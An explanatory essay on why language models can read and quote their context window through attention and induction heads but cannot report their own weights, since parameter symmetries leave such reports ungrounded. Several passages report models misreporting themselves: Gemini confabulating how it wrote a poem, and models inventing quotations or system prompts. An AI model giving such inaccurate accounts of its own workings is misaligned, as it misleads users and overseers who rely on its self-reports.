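# Why a language model cannot reliably introspect on its own weights, and how that differs from reading its context window

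## Prompts, weights and activations, and what privileged access means

A large language model takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. The result depends on the input text and on the model's weights (or parameters), a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that the model uses to compute its output. When people ask a model about itself, how far to trust the answer depends a good deal on whether the question is about the input text or the weights.

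Suppose a user asks a model, "What does your system prompt say?" The system prompt is text that a developer has placed at the start of the model's input, often out of the user's sight. The model receives it in the same sequence as the question, so it can answer by copying. It may copy badly, or follow an instruction to keep the text secret, but the information is in its input. Now suppose the user asks for the value of one of the model's weights, such as the entry in row 12, column 300 of a particular matrix in the fifth layer. This question also has a definite answer, which an engineer with the model's file could quickly look up, but the number appears nowhere in the input. The model uses the number while processing the question, but using a number in a calculation does not make the calculation about that number. If the model replies "0.0173", the most likely explanation is that this is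 the kind of number that would follow such a question in a piece of text.

### One sentence on its way through a model

Suppose the input is "Paris lies on the". The model receives it as tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word or a single character, according to *LLMs*, a page of an introductory Google course. This phrase might make four tokens. They join everything else in the context window, which *Context windows*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, defines as all the text a model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. The window includes the system prompt, the user's messages, tool results and the model's earlier output. The documentation compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. For recent Claude models, the window holds up to a million tokens. The system prompt usually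 takes up little of the window. In a simulated coding session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, it fills 4,200 of 200,000 tokens, loads before anything else and stays hidden from the user.

An older and smaller model gives sizes that are easier to follow. In the first Llama model with 6.7 billion weights, as the tutorial *Transformer* lays it out, each token becomes a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the vectors then pass through 32 layers that keep the same shape. Inside a layer, a component called attention brings in information from other positions in the text. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, gives the textbook form of the MLP as

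$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The vector coming in is $h$, and $\Delta h$ is what the MLP adds to it. The function $\sigma$ is a simple one, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are weights, which are the same for every input. The vectors $h$ and $\Delta h$ are activations, temporary numbers that the model computes anew for each text from the input and the weights. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Seine", or the first fragment of it, should get a high probability. A forward pass is one such run from input tokens to probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the context and starts the next pass.

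Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" changes nearly all of the 524,288 numbers that the 32 layers output for four tokens (4 × 32 × 4,096), which is how the model can produce "Tiber" instead. The 6.7 billion weights stay the same.

A model's weights change during training, when an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more probable. During inference, when the finished model runs, the weights normally stay fixed, however long the conversation gets. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) contrasts this with people, whose brains change as they talk. A language model works at each turn from the history in its context window, so a different model given that history would carry on as if it had been in the conversation all along. The second model would have whatever the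 first "remembers" of the exchange, but it would process that text with its own weights.

Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. A variant that takes less computation is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The most common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation.

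The word "normally" above allows for exceptions that researchers have built. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) is about language models that update their own weights in sequence. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion weights read its hidden states and weights, found where it was failing, edited the weights, compared the edited version with the unedited one and kept only the edits that passed. The limit on self-knowledge concerns ordinary chat sessions, which include no such step.

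### Four things a question about "itself" may concern

When a user asks a model about "you", the word can point to quite different objects, and different evidence would settle each question.

| Object | Example question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | "What is the second rule in your system prompt?" | The text of the prompt |
| Weights | "Which of your layers did the last fine-tuning change most?" | The weight files from before and after |
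| Activations | "Is the concept of a river active inside you as you process this sentence?" | A recording of the activations in that forward pass |
| Behaviour | "Would you take a certain £50 over a coin-flip for £120?" | Running the model on that choice many times |

Research on the subject often uses a coarser division. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which is the probability of each next word $a$ given the text so far, $s$. A model has policy introspection if, when asked, it can accurately compute some property of that policy, such as the second word of the reply it would give, without first writing the reply out. Mechanistic introspection is broader. The property may also involve the parameters $\theta$, so predictions about internal activations and circuits are included. Li's *Introspective Interpretability* similarly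 separates descriptions of a model's behaviour from descriptions of its features, circuits or parameters.

Both schemes group weights and activations together, which hides a difference that matters here. Each layer's activations are available to the next layer, so an activation could affect a report about itself. Later layers don't receive the weights, only the results of multiplying by them. Without further argument, evidence that a model can report on its activations is therefore only weak evidence that it can report on its weights. Naphade and colleagues call mechanistic introspection very limited even in large models, but they say so in passing. They tested only policy introspection and left mechanistic introspection to future work.

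### Thin and thick definitions of introspection

A self-report is any statement a model makes about itself, accurate or not. Researchers disagree about which self-reports count as introspection, and this is partly why they disagree about whether models can introspect.

Comșa and Shanahan offer a definition of introspection that they call lightweight. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model, and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This excludes the account Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when they asked it to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it had written it. The model said it had jotted down words and phrases and read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They argue that the most likely source of this account is the many descriptions of creative work by human writers in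 the training data. The usual term for this is confabulation, meaning a plausible account of oneself that is not based on what it describes. Their definition does include cases where a model infers one of its own settings from the style of a sentence it has just written. In their experiment, the setting was sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) disagree with them about that last case. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, the person can correctly say that they have a fever. Their report is accurate and caused by an internal state, but nobody would say that they introspected, because anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer.

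A language model lacks privileged access to its own weights. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, illustrate privileged access with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or some measurement. Song and colleagues turn this asymmetry into a test for AI. A process counts as introspection if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. It doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. Because the test compares computation rather than money or time, an outsider's slow hardware doesn't help the model pass.

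The test matters in practice because there is no particular reason to ask the model for information that an outside evaluator can get just as easily.

Whether a model has privileged access depends largely on which outsider it is compared with. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, use a second, stronger model that has the first one's training data and gets the same question, though their experiments substituted examples of the first model's behaviour for the full training data. Li's second model gets equal resources for training and for answering, plus access to the first model's inputs and outputs. Aoki and colleagues ask whether an observer who knows only the input and output texts could reliably recover the quantity. A model that could correctly state an arbitrary weight would have a clear advantage over any of these observers. It would have none over an engineer with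 the weight file, because looking up one number takes almost no effort and does not fail. Song and colleagues say that if a model had a shortcut to the value of a single neuron, this would not intuitively count as introspection, and that one could amend the definition to exclude it. A single weight is at least as low-level, so on some readings even a perfect report of a weight would not count as introspection, though it would refute the claim that models cannot read their weights.

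Under a workable definition between the thin and thick ones, a model introspects when it correctly reports an internal fact about itself through a process that depends on that fact and not only on public evidence. Privileged access, as Song and colleagues use the term, is the test of whether such a process gives the model any advantage.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

A model can make true statements about itself without introspecting. Binder and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o stating that it is GPT-4o from OpenAI, which is true but very probably comes from the fine-tuning data or the prompt. A model that says it is bad at three-digit multiplication may also be right, but if its training included many corrections of its multiplication, another model with the same data could have drawn the same conclusion. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language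 Models* that a model can accurately call itself a transformer-based language model because of its training, without inspecting its own architecture.

Questions about weights have the same problem, and a model can also sometimes answer them correctly by guessing. Many weights in a typical network are close to zero, so a model that always answered "about 0.01" would often be roughly right. A second model, or a person with a little background knowledge, would do just as well.

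Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, therefore requires more than an accurate report. The report must also be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state's influence on the report must be internal, which excludes conclusions the model draws from something odd in its earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the fact about its state internally before or while it reports it, rather than just producing a word that the state makes likely. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments do not show this directly.

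Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the same point more strongly in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, arguing that privileged access is necessary for introspection in the strong sense but not sufficient. They borrow a distinction from programming between ordinary programs, which use values in memory, and "reflective" programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold might be highly reliable, but it would still be only an alarm. One can reply that a reliable alarm is enough for many practical purposes, and it would meet Song and colleagues' criterion unless outsiders could match it with little computation. Singh and colleagues' argument concerns activations, but the distinction between using a value and having a description of it is also the clearest way to explain the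 problem with weights.

A standard language model uses its weights in every forward pass, but its architecture has no built-in way to provide their values, or a description of them, in a form the model can process and put into words. The model may still have some access to its internal variables and intermediate computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* judges that privileged access of this kind is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, though it is neither universal nor reliable.

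A model's weights shape everything it says about itself, even though it cannot reliably introspect on them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure, although nobody had trained it to say so. Fine-tuning had changed the weights, and the changed weights led the model to describe its code correctly. But this statement is about the model's behaviour, and a model could arrive at it without access to the value of any weight.

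## How a model reads its context window

A model first looks up a vector for each token in a table, and the vector for "heron" is the same in a poem as in a system prompt. To answer a question about its prompt, the model has to move information from the prompt's positions to the position where it predicts the next token. Attention does all of this, because the MLP processes each position separately.

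### Attention with three tokens

The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The model multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score for how much of the second position's value should go to the first. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked in rows, $d$ is the length of a query or key, and $QK^T$ holds the dot product of every query with every key. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score in a row and divides each result by their sum, which gives proportions that add up to one.

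For example, if the text is "grey heron flew", with one token per word, the query at "flew" might be (2, 0, 0, 2). These numbers are invented, but in a real model the trained matrices produce them.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Proportion | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (10, 0) |
| heron | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (0, 10) |
| flew | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (5, 5) |

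Multiplying each value by its proportion and adding the products gives (1.35, 8.65), which is mostly the value from "heron". The model adds a transformed version of this sum to the vector at "flew", so later layers at that position have information about what flew.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so long vectors tend to give large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax to extremes where training gets almost no signal. Without the division, "heron" would get 98% in the example.

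The model also sets the score for every later token to minus infinity, which makes its proportion zero. "Flew" can therefore use information from the earlier word "heron", but not the reverse. Each layer has several attention heads, which run these comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices. The version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights has 1,024 heads in 32 layers.

### From the question to "heron"

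Suppose a system prompt contains "The code word is heron". The user asks for the code word, and the model has started its reply with "The code word is". The classic account of what happens next comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It needs two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token" head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "heron" in the system prompt now also carries the information that "is" came just before.
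2. In a later layer, an induction head at the last "is" of the reply produces a query that matches keys of the kind "comes after 'is'". The position of "heron" has such a key. The head passes on its value, which raises the score of "heron" as the next token.

An induction head can match on several recent tokens rather than only the last one. Many words in a long prompt follow "is", but "code word is" probably occurs only once before the reply.

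Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on a sequence of random tokens shown to the model twice. During the second showing, an induction head attends to the token that came next the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it. Knowledge of English doesn't help with random tokens, so the rule has to work for any pair. This is why a developer can pick any code word, including one that never followed "is" in the training data. Models with a single layer don't develop induction heads, because the second step needs the result of the first.

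Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they switched off a head and measured the effect. Their evidence was, as they acknowledged, causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. They also proposed that induction heads account for most of what models learn from their context, a claim that has held up less well. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave 12 models prompts with ten worked examples of a task and then a new case. In models above a billion weights, switching off induction heads did about as little harm as switching off random heads, as long as a separate group of heads that encode the task as a whole was left on. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads still mattered more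 than the other group in all but the smallest models. The correction therefore mostly concerns learning a task from examples, whereas repeating a code word is much closer to plain copying.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found causal evidence in a commercial model too. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, they studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". They broke attention scores down into contributions from features, which are patterns in the activations that researchers can label, and found both steps. One set of heads copied information from "Aunt" to "Sally", so that the position of "Sally" carried a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads, at the second "Aunt", matched that feature and brought "Sally" forward. When the researchers removed the feature from the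 keys of these heads (roughly 3–10% of all heads), Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts, which its training had made likely.

The match doesn't have to be literal. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in the same model that attended from the word "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". It matched on the vowel sound, then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can weigh partial matches as well as exact ones. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, but it still retrieves a token by matching what came before it.

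A model can also answer with just "Heron", which leaves no repeated phrase to match. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) studied this kind of case by scoring each head on how often it attends to a token in a long text while the model is copying that token into its answer. Typically under 5% of heads score high, according to *DySCO* (2026). *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that find the relevant passage by meaning and don't copy it word for word.

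Finding an agent's code word gets harder when the system prompt gives twenty agents one each, because the model has to keep track of which word belongs to whom. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied lists like this ("Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie") in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. They moved activations from a run on one list into a run on another, with the lists built so that each possible mechanism would lead to a different answer. The models used a mix of three mechanisms. One uses the pair's position in the list, as in "the second pair", another uses the partner word, and the third uses a pointer to the answer itself. With twenty pairs, the position mechanism worked well near both ends of the list but accounted for only about 20% of behaviour in the middle, where its signal spread over neighbouring entries. The other two mechanisms partly make up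 for this. I guess that when a model gives the wrong agent's code word, it is often one from nearby in the list, though that goes beyond what they tested.

Language models also use largely different attention heads to copy exact words and to copy meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, switched off the 32 heads in Llama-2-7B that did most to copy single tokens, then asked the model to repeat a sentence word for word. It paraphrased the sentence instead. Llama-3-8B, under the same treatment, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The heads that copy whole words by meaning still worked, but nonsense strings, which have no meaning to copy, came out wrong. So a model that summarizes its system prompt well may not be able to quote it.

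### The cache, and the model's own words

Tokens never draw on what comes after them, so later text can't change the keys and values at earlier positions. The software can therefore compute each key and value once and store them in the key-value cache for later steps. In the Llama model with 6.7 billion weights, each token adds 262,144 numbers to the cache, because each of the 32 layers stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each.

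These keys and values encode more than the word itself. At the twentieth layer, the key and value for "heron" are computed from a vector that nineteen layers have already modified, so a later token can use the results of that processing. Kamath and colleagues found an example in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku's internal state at the position of the 1945 option marked it as correct, and attention heads at the end of the prompt used that mark to select the letter of the answer. When the researchers changed the mark on different options, Haiku's answer changed.

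Luger and colleagues describe an odder case, in a text about a trip to Zambia. One head copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to an unrelated word, "a". A later head then attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to that "a", responding to a country that didn't fit. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone reading only the transcript couldn't tell why that word mattered.

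When a model reads its context, it uses the text and activations it computed earlier from that text. It can't read its weights this way, because the matrices that produce the keys and values have no position in the sequence, and so no key for a query to match. The cache normally contains only what the model can recompute from the text. If the application deletes the cache and runs the same model on the same text, it gets the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences.

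The model's own reply is also part of the context, which is how "The code word is" could help to retrieve "heron". Models that reason in writing before they answer rely heavily on this. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of three-token sequences in such reasoning that also appeared in the prompt. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20.0% for a Claude model to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. At 64,000 tokens, it was 29.7% for the Claude model and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Copying a relevant line to the end of the context puts it near the tokens the model generates next, but a mistake in the copy also becomes part of the input. If the model writes "The code word is hero", it may draw on either "hero" or the original "heron" in the rest of its reply.

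### Where reading fails

Training gives models a lot of practice at copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, appear earlier in the same 4,000-token context. But training rewards good predictions on average, and *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) argues that this doesn't guarantee a long passage will be right from start to finish. A model that gets 99.9% of tokens right, with independent errors, would copy a thousand tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time.

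Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured exact copying directly. The text was in the context, and apart from trivial differences in spacing a single wrong character counted as failure. These are some of their results, in per cent of passages copied exactly:

| Text to copy | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 56.0 | 16.3 | 96.5 |
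| Passages from scientific articles | 77.2 | 77.2 | 94.5 |
| Python code | 97.4 | 80.4 | 97.8 |
| Random key strings | 99.2 | 67.2 | 90.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied random strings almost perfectly and did worst on contracts. The contract task also required it to find the right clause, stop in the right place and put the result into a structured format, so most of its errors there probably have little to do with copying characters. Fine-tuning supports this explanation, since 658 practice examples raised Qwen3-8B's score on contracts from 16% to 96%. But Qwen3-8B failed on a third of the random strings, which it could reproduce only by copying. Zhang and colleagues traced one failure in which the model changed "IPv" to "Ipv" in the middle of an otherwise correct copy because the wrong token scored slightly higher. In another, it stopped after one sentence of a longer passage. The only OpenAI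 and Google models they tested were small, so these figures don't show how well the largest commercial models quote.

Models make more errors with longer contexts, though how many more depends a good deal on the model. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents and found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Most models also invented more. GLM 4.5 Air made up answers about things absent from the documents 3.4% of the time at the shorter length and 12.4% at the longer, while one model got no worse. *ATLAS* (2026) followed 26 models up to a million tokens. Most declined steadily up to 128,000, after which some lost only another 5–15 points and others dropped sharply. Harder tasks also lower accuracy. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*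 (2026) tested models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. The leading commercial models did quite well on several of the basic versions of its tasks, but scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. A model that can take in a million tokens may therefore still be unreliable at using a given line.

To save memory, designers may limit some of a model's layers to attending to the most recent few hundred tokens instead of the whole window. Godey and Artzi trained a model with 1.7 billion weights in which every layer could attend only to the last 256 tokens, then tested it on retrieving a seven-digit number from texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. It scored 14.3% on average. A version with an added component that could point to any earlier token and copy it scored 99.4%.

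Questions about spelling are difficult for a different reason. The model receives each token as an entry in its vocabulary, without its letters. Luger and colleagues note that Haiku's tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability". If "heron" is a single token, the model can copy it without using its spelling. To count the letters, it must have learned the spelling in training. A model can therefore quote the code word correctly and miscount its letters in the same reply.

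When a conversation outgrows the context window, the application may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. The user can still scroll up to the first message, but the model can't quote it if only a summary remains. If asked to, the model may write something that fits the summary and present it as a quotation.

If a developer has told the model to keep its system prompt secret, the model may refuse to quote it or claim not to have one. Neither response is evidence that the model couldn't have quoted it. The prompt may still visibly affect the rest of the conversation, for example if it tells the model to respond in a certain way when someone types "heron".

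All of this reading depends on the weights, because they determine which keys match which queries and what each head passes on. A model can fail to find a sentence that is plainly in its context, or report one that isn't. These errors are manageable because the original text exists outside the model. A developer can easily compare a quoted system prompt with the file, character by character. A user who can't see the file can ask again in a fresh session and compare the answers, but this check is weaker, because a model that invents a plausible system prompt once may well invent a similar one the second time.

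## How weights produce an answer without being read

In mathematical notation, a language model is a function:

$$y = f(x;\theta)$$

Here $x$ is the sequence of tokens in the context window, $\theta$ is all the weights, and $y$ is the list of probabilities for the next token. Only $x$ is the input. The weights come after the semicolon because they determine which function $f$ is. Similarly, a shop's till that adds tax by computing "price × 1.2" uses 1.2 in every calculation, but only the price is entered.

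The weights have no position in $x$, so attention can't retrieve them unless someone prints some of them and pastes them into the prompt.

The training software does go through every weight, but it runs outside $f$. Its results go into the next version of $\theta$, and the model doesn't receive them as text.

### What a layer passes on

The MLP in each layer starts by multiplying the incoming vector $h$ by a weight matrix. For a single hidden unit, numbered $i$, the calculation is

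$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}h_j + b_i$$

Suppose $h$ has only three entries, (2, 1, −1), the unit's weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and $b_i$ is zero. The products are 1.0, 0.3 and −0.1, and the unit gets their sum, 1.2. Weights of (0.1, 0.9, −0.1) would also have given 1.2. The next step receives only the sum, not the weights or the separate products. The second matrix in the MLP also passes on only sums of products, and attention passes on only the results of its calculations. The model never produces a description of a weight, such as its value or its place in the matrix.

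A small exception occurs at the first step, when the model looks up the vector for "heron". That vector is a row of the token table, whose entries are weights, and in a Llama model it enters the activations unchanged. But later layers use these numbers as information about the word "heron", and nothing marks them as weights or identifies which row they came from. To report the 300th entry, the model would need a later component that picks out that entry and converts it into digits. Training on ordinary text creates little pressure to develop one.

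### A network with four weights

A very small network shows how much the output leaves out:

$$f(x) = 3\cdot\text{relu}(2x) + 5\cdot\text{relu}(-x)$$

The relu function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network has four weights, with 2 and 3 in the branch for positive inputs and −1 and 5 in the branch for negative inputs.

At $x = 1$, the positive branch computes relu(2) = 2 and multiplies it by 3. The negative branch computes relu(−1) = 0 and multiplies it by 5, which gives zero, so the output is 6. If the 5 were 5,000, the output would still be 6. The negative branch's weights have no visible effect in this run, although they would at $x = -1$.

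Now swap the 2 and the 3:

| Input | Hidden values, original | Output | Hidden values, after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 6 | 3 and 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 and 0 | 12 | 6 and 0 | 12 |
| −1 | 0 and 1 | 5 | 0 and 1 | 5 |

The output is the same for every $x$, because one network multiplies a positive input by 2 × 3 and the other by 3 × 2. At $x = 1$, one hidden value is 2 in the first network and 3 in the second, but multiplying it by the other weight removes the difference. No other part of either network receives the hidden value.

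Suppose we ask the network about itself. It only takes numbers, so we let the input 7 stand for "Which weight do you apply first to a positive input?" The correct answer is 2 before the swap and 3 afterwards, but the network outputs 42 both times. Choosing a different number to stand for the question wouldn't help, because both networks give the same output for any input.

### The same swap in a transformer

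A change to the weights that leaves $f$ the same for every input is a symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general form of the swap. Take a hidden unit with incoming weights $\mathbf{w}$, a constant $b$ and outgoing weights $\mathbf{a}$, in a network that uses relu or a similar function. For any positive number $\alpha$, the replacement

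$$(\mathbf{w},\, b,\, \mathbf{a}) \mapsto (\alpha\mathbf{w},\, \alpha b,\, \alpha^{-1}\mathbf{a})$$

leaves the unit's contribution to the output unchanged. Swapping the 2 and the 3 is the case where $\alpha$ is 1.5. One can also reorder the hidden units of a layer, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that larger networks inherit the symmetries of their parts. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) says that one can reorder the hidden units of each MLP in a transformer independently of the others. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 has 80 MLPs with 28,672 hidden units each, and the number of possible orders for one MLP has more than 115,000 digits. Llama 3 doesn't use relu, but its MLPs multiply two sets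 of hidden values together, so one can scale up the weights that produce one of the sets and scale down the outgoing weights to match.

Attention has symmetries too. In the earlier example, the query at "flew" was (2, 0, 0, 2), the key at "heron" was (2, 1, 0, 1), and their dot product was 6. Doubling every weight that produces queries and halving every weight that produces keys would change the vectors to (4, 0, 0, 4) and (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), but their dot product would still be 6. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists this as one of a family of changes to the query and key matrices, along with a similar family for the matrices that handle values. It also lists LoRA adapters, whose effect depends only on the product of two small matrices, so two adapters can contain different numbers and make exactly the same change to a model.

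Because of these symmetries, a model cannot reliably report the entry in row 12, column 300 of one of its weight matrices. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two equivalent sets of weights, so that $f(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta')$ for every input $x$. The question "What is the entry in row 12, column 300 of this matrix?" is one such input. If the matrix belongs to an MLP and $\theta'$ reorders its hidden units, the right answer almost certainly changes, but the model's probability of giving any particular reply, such as "0.0173", stays the same.

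The argument applies even to a model that answers correctly. A developer could train a model to recite one entry of a weight matrix, then reorder the hidden units, and the model would still recite the old number. Its original answer was correct but didn't depend on where that number was in the matrix, so it fails Lindsey's requirement that a different internal state should lead to a different report.

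This argument has two limits. First, computers round as they add, so reordering a long sum can change the last digits of the result, though it's hard to see how a model could work out the new entry from that. Second, and more importantly, the argument covers only facts on which equivalent sets of weights differ. It doesn't rule out knowledge of what they have in common, such as the product of 6 in the small network or the way a language model tends to answer a certain question. Outsiders have inferred some facts about models' architecture from their outputs, but a model that learned such facts the same way would have no privileged access to them.

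### How many numbers there are

The architecture table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives enough detail to compare the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model with its activations. The main activations are the vectors that each layer passes to the next. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) gives the formula for Llama MLPs, which have three matrices each.

| Part of the model | Calculation | Numbers |
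|---|---|---|
| Main activations for one token | 80 layers × 8,192 | 655,360 |
| MLP weights | 80 × 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 | 56.4 billion |
| Attention weights | 80 × (2 × 8,192 × 8,192 + 2 × 8,192 × 1,024) | 12.1 billion |
| Token tables for input and output | 2 × 128,000 × 8,192 | 2.1 billion |

There are about 70.5 billion weights, or roughly 108,000 for each main activation, so the activations for one token are far too few to hold a copy of the weights.

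The comparison between activations and weights rules out only the idea that the model has a complete picture of its weights available as it processes each token. Over a full context of 131,072 tokens, the model computes about 86 billion main activations, which is more than the number of weights, and a report about a single weight needs only one number. The case against reading individual weights rests instead on the symmetries and on the lack of any step that describes the weights.

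### How a fact comes out of the weights

Models draw a lot of information from their weights. If you ask Llama 3 for the capital of France, "Paris" isn't in the context, so the answer must come from training. This can look like the model is reading a stored fact.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case with the name "Michael Jordan". An MLP first combines the two names into a pattern for this person. Other weights respond to that pattern by adding associated information, such as "plays basketball", to the activations. Models represent many more features than they have hidden units, so these associations generally hold between patterns spread over many units, and there usually isn't a single weight that means "basketball".

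This picture goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues treated each hidden unit of an MLP as a memory with two parts. The unit's incoming weights, the "key", respond to a pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights, the "value", make certain next words more likely. These aren't the keys and values of attention. They took 160 units from a 16-layer model and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students identified at least one recognisable pattern for every unit. One unit responded to phrases about TV shows, and another to text that broke off partway through a range of times.

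The values were harder to interpret. In the lower layers, a value's top-ranked word almost never matched the word that followed the text that best activated its key. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to about 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer. The rest output zero, like the silent branch in the small network, so most of these memories did not affect that answer.

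In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where GPT-2 XL recalls individual facts. They ran the model three times on prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". The first run was normal, and in the second they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model answer incorrectly. In the third, they kept the noise but put back one activation from the normal run, then measured how far this restored the probability of "Seattle".

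Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position seemed to come from the MLPs, since restoring their contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and add them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

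They tested this by changing the weights. If a matrix $W$ turns the activation $k_*$ for "Space Needle" into a vector that leads to "Seattle", one can look for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that turns it into a vector $v_*$ that leads to "Paris":

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the activations that ordinary text produces at this point, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible. The vector $\Lambda$ supplies the difference between the old result and the new one. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. An edited model can answer "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower because of its training and for the Space Needle because a researcher changed a matrix, and the answer doesn't show which was the cause.

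Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the success of these edits doesn't confirm that Meng and colleagues had found where the facts were. They located 652 facts in GPT-J with the same noise test, then edited each fact at several layers. Edits worked over 96% of the time on average at every layer they tried except the last, including layers where the test had found little sign of the fact, so an edit can evidently override a fact at a place where the model doesn't store it. Once they accounted for which layer they had edited, the location of the fact explained only another 0.1% of the variation in success.

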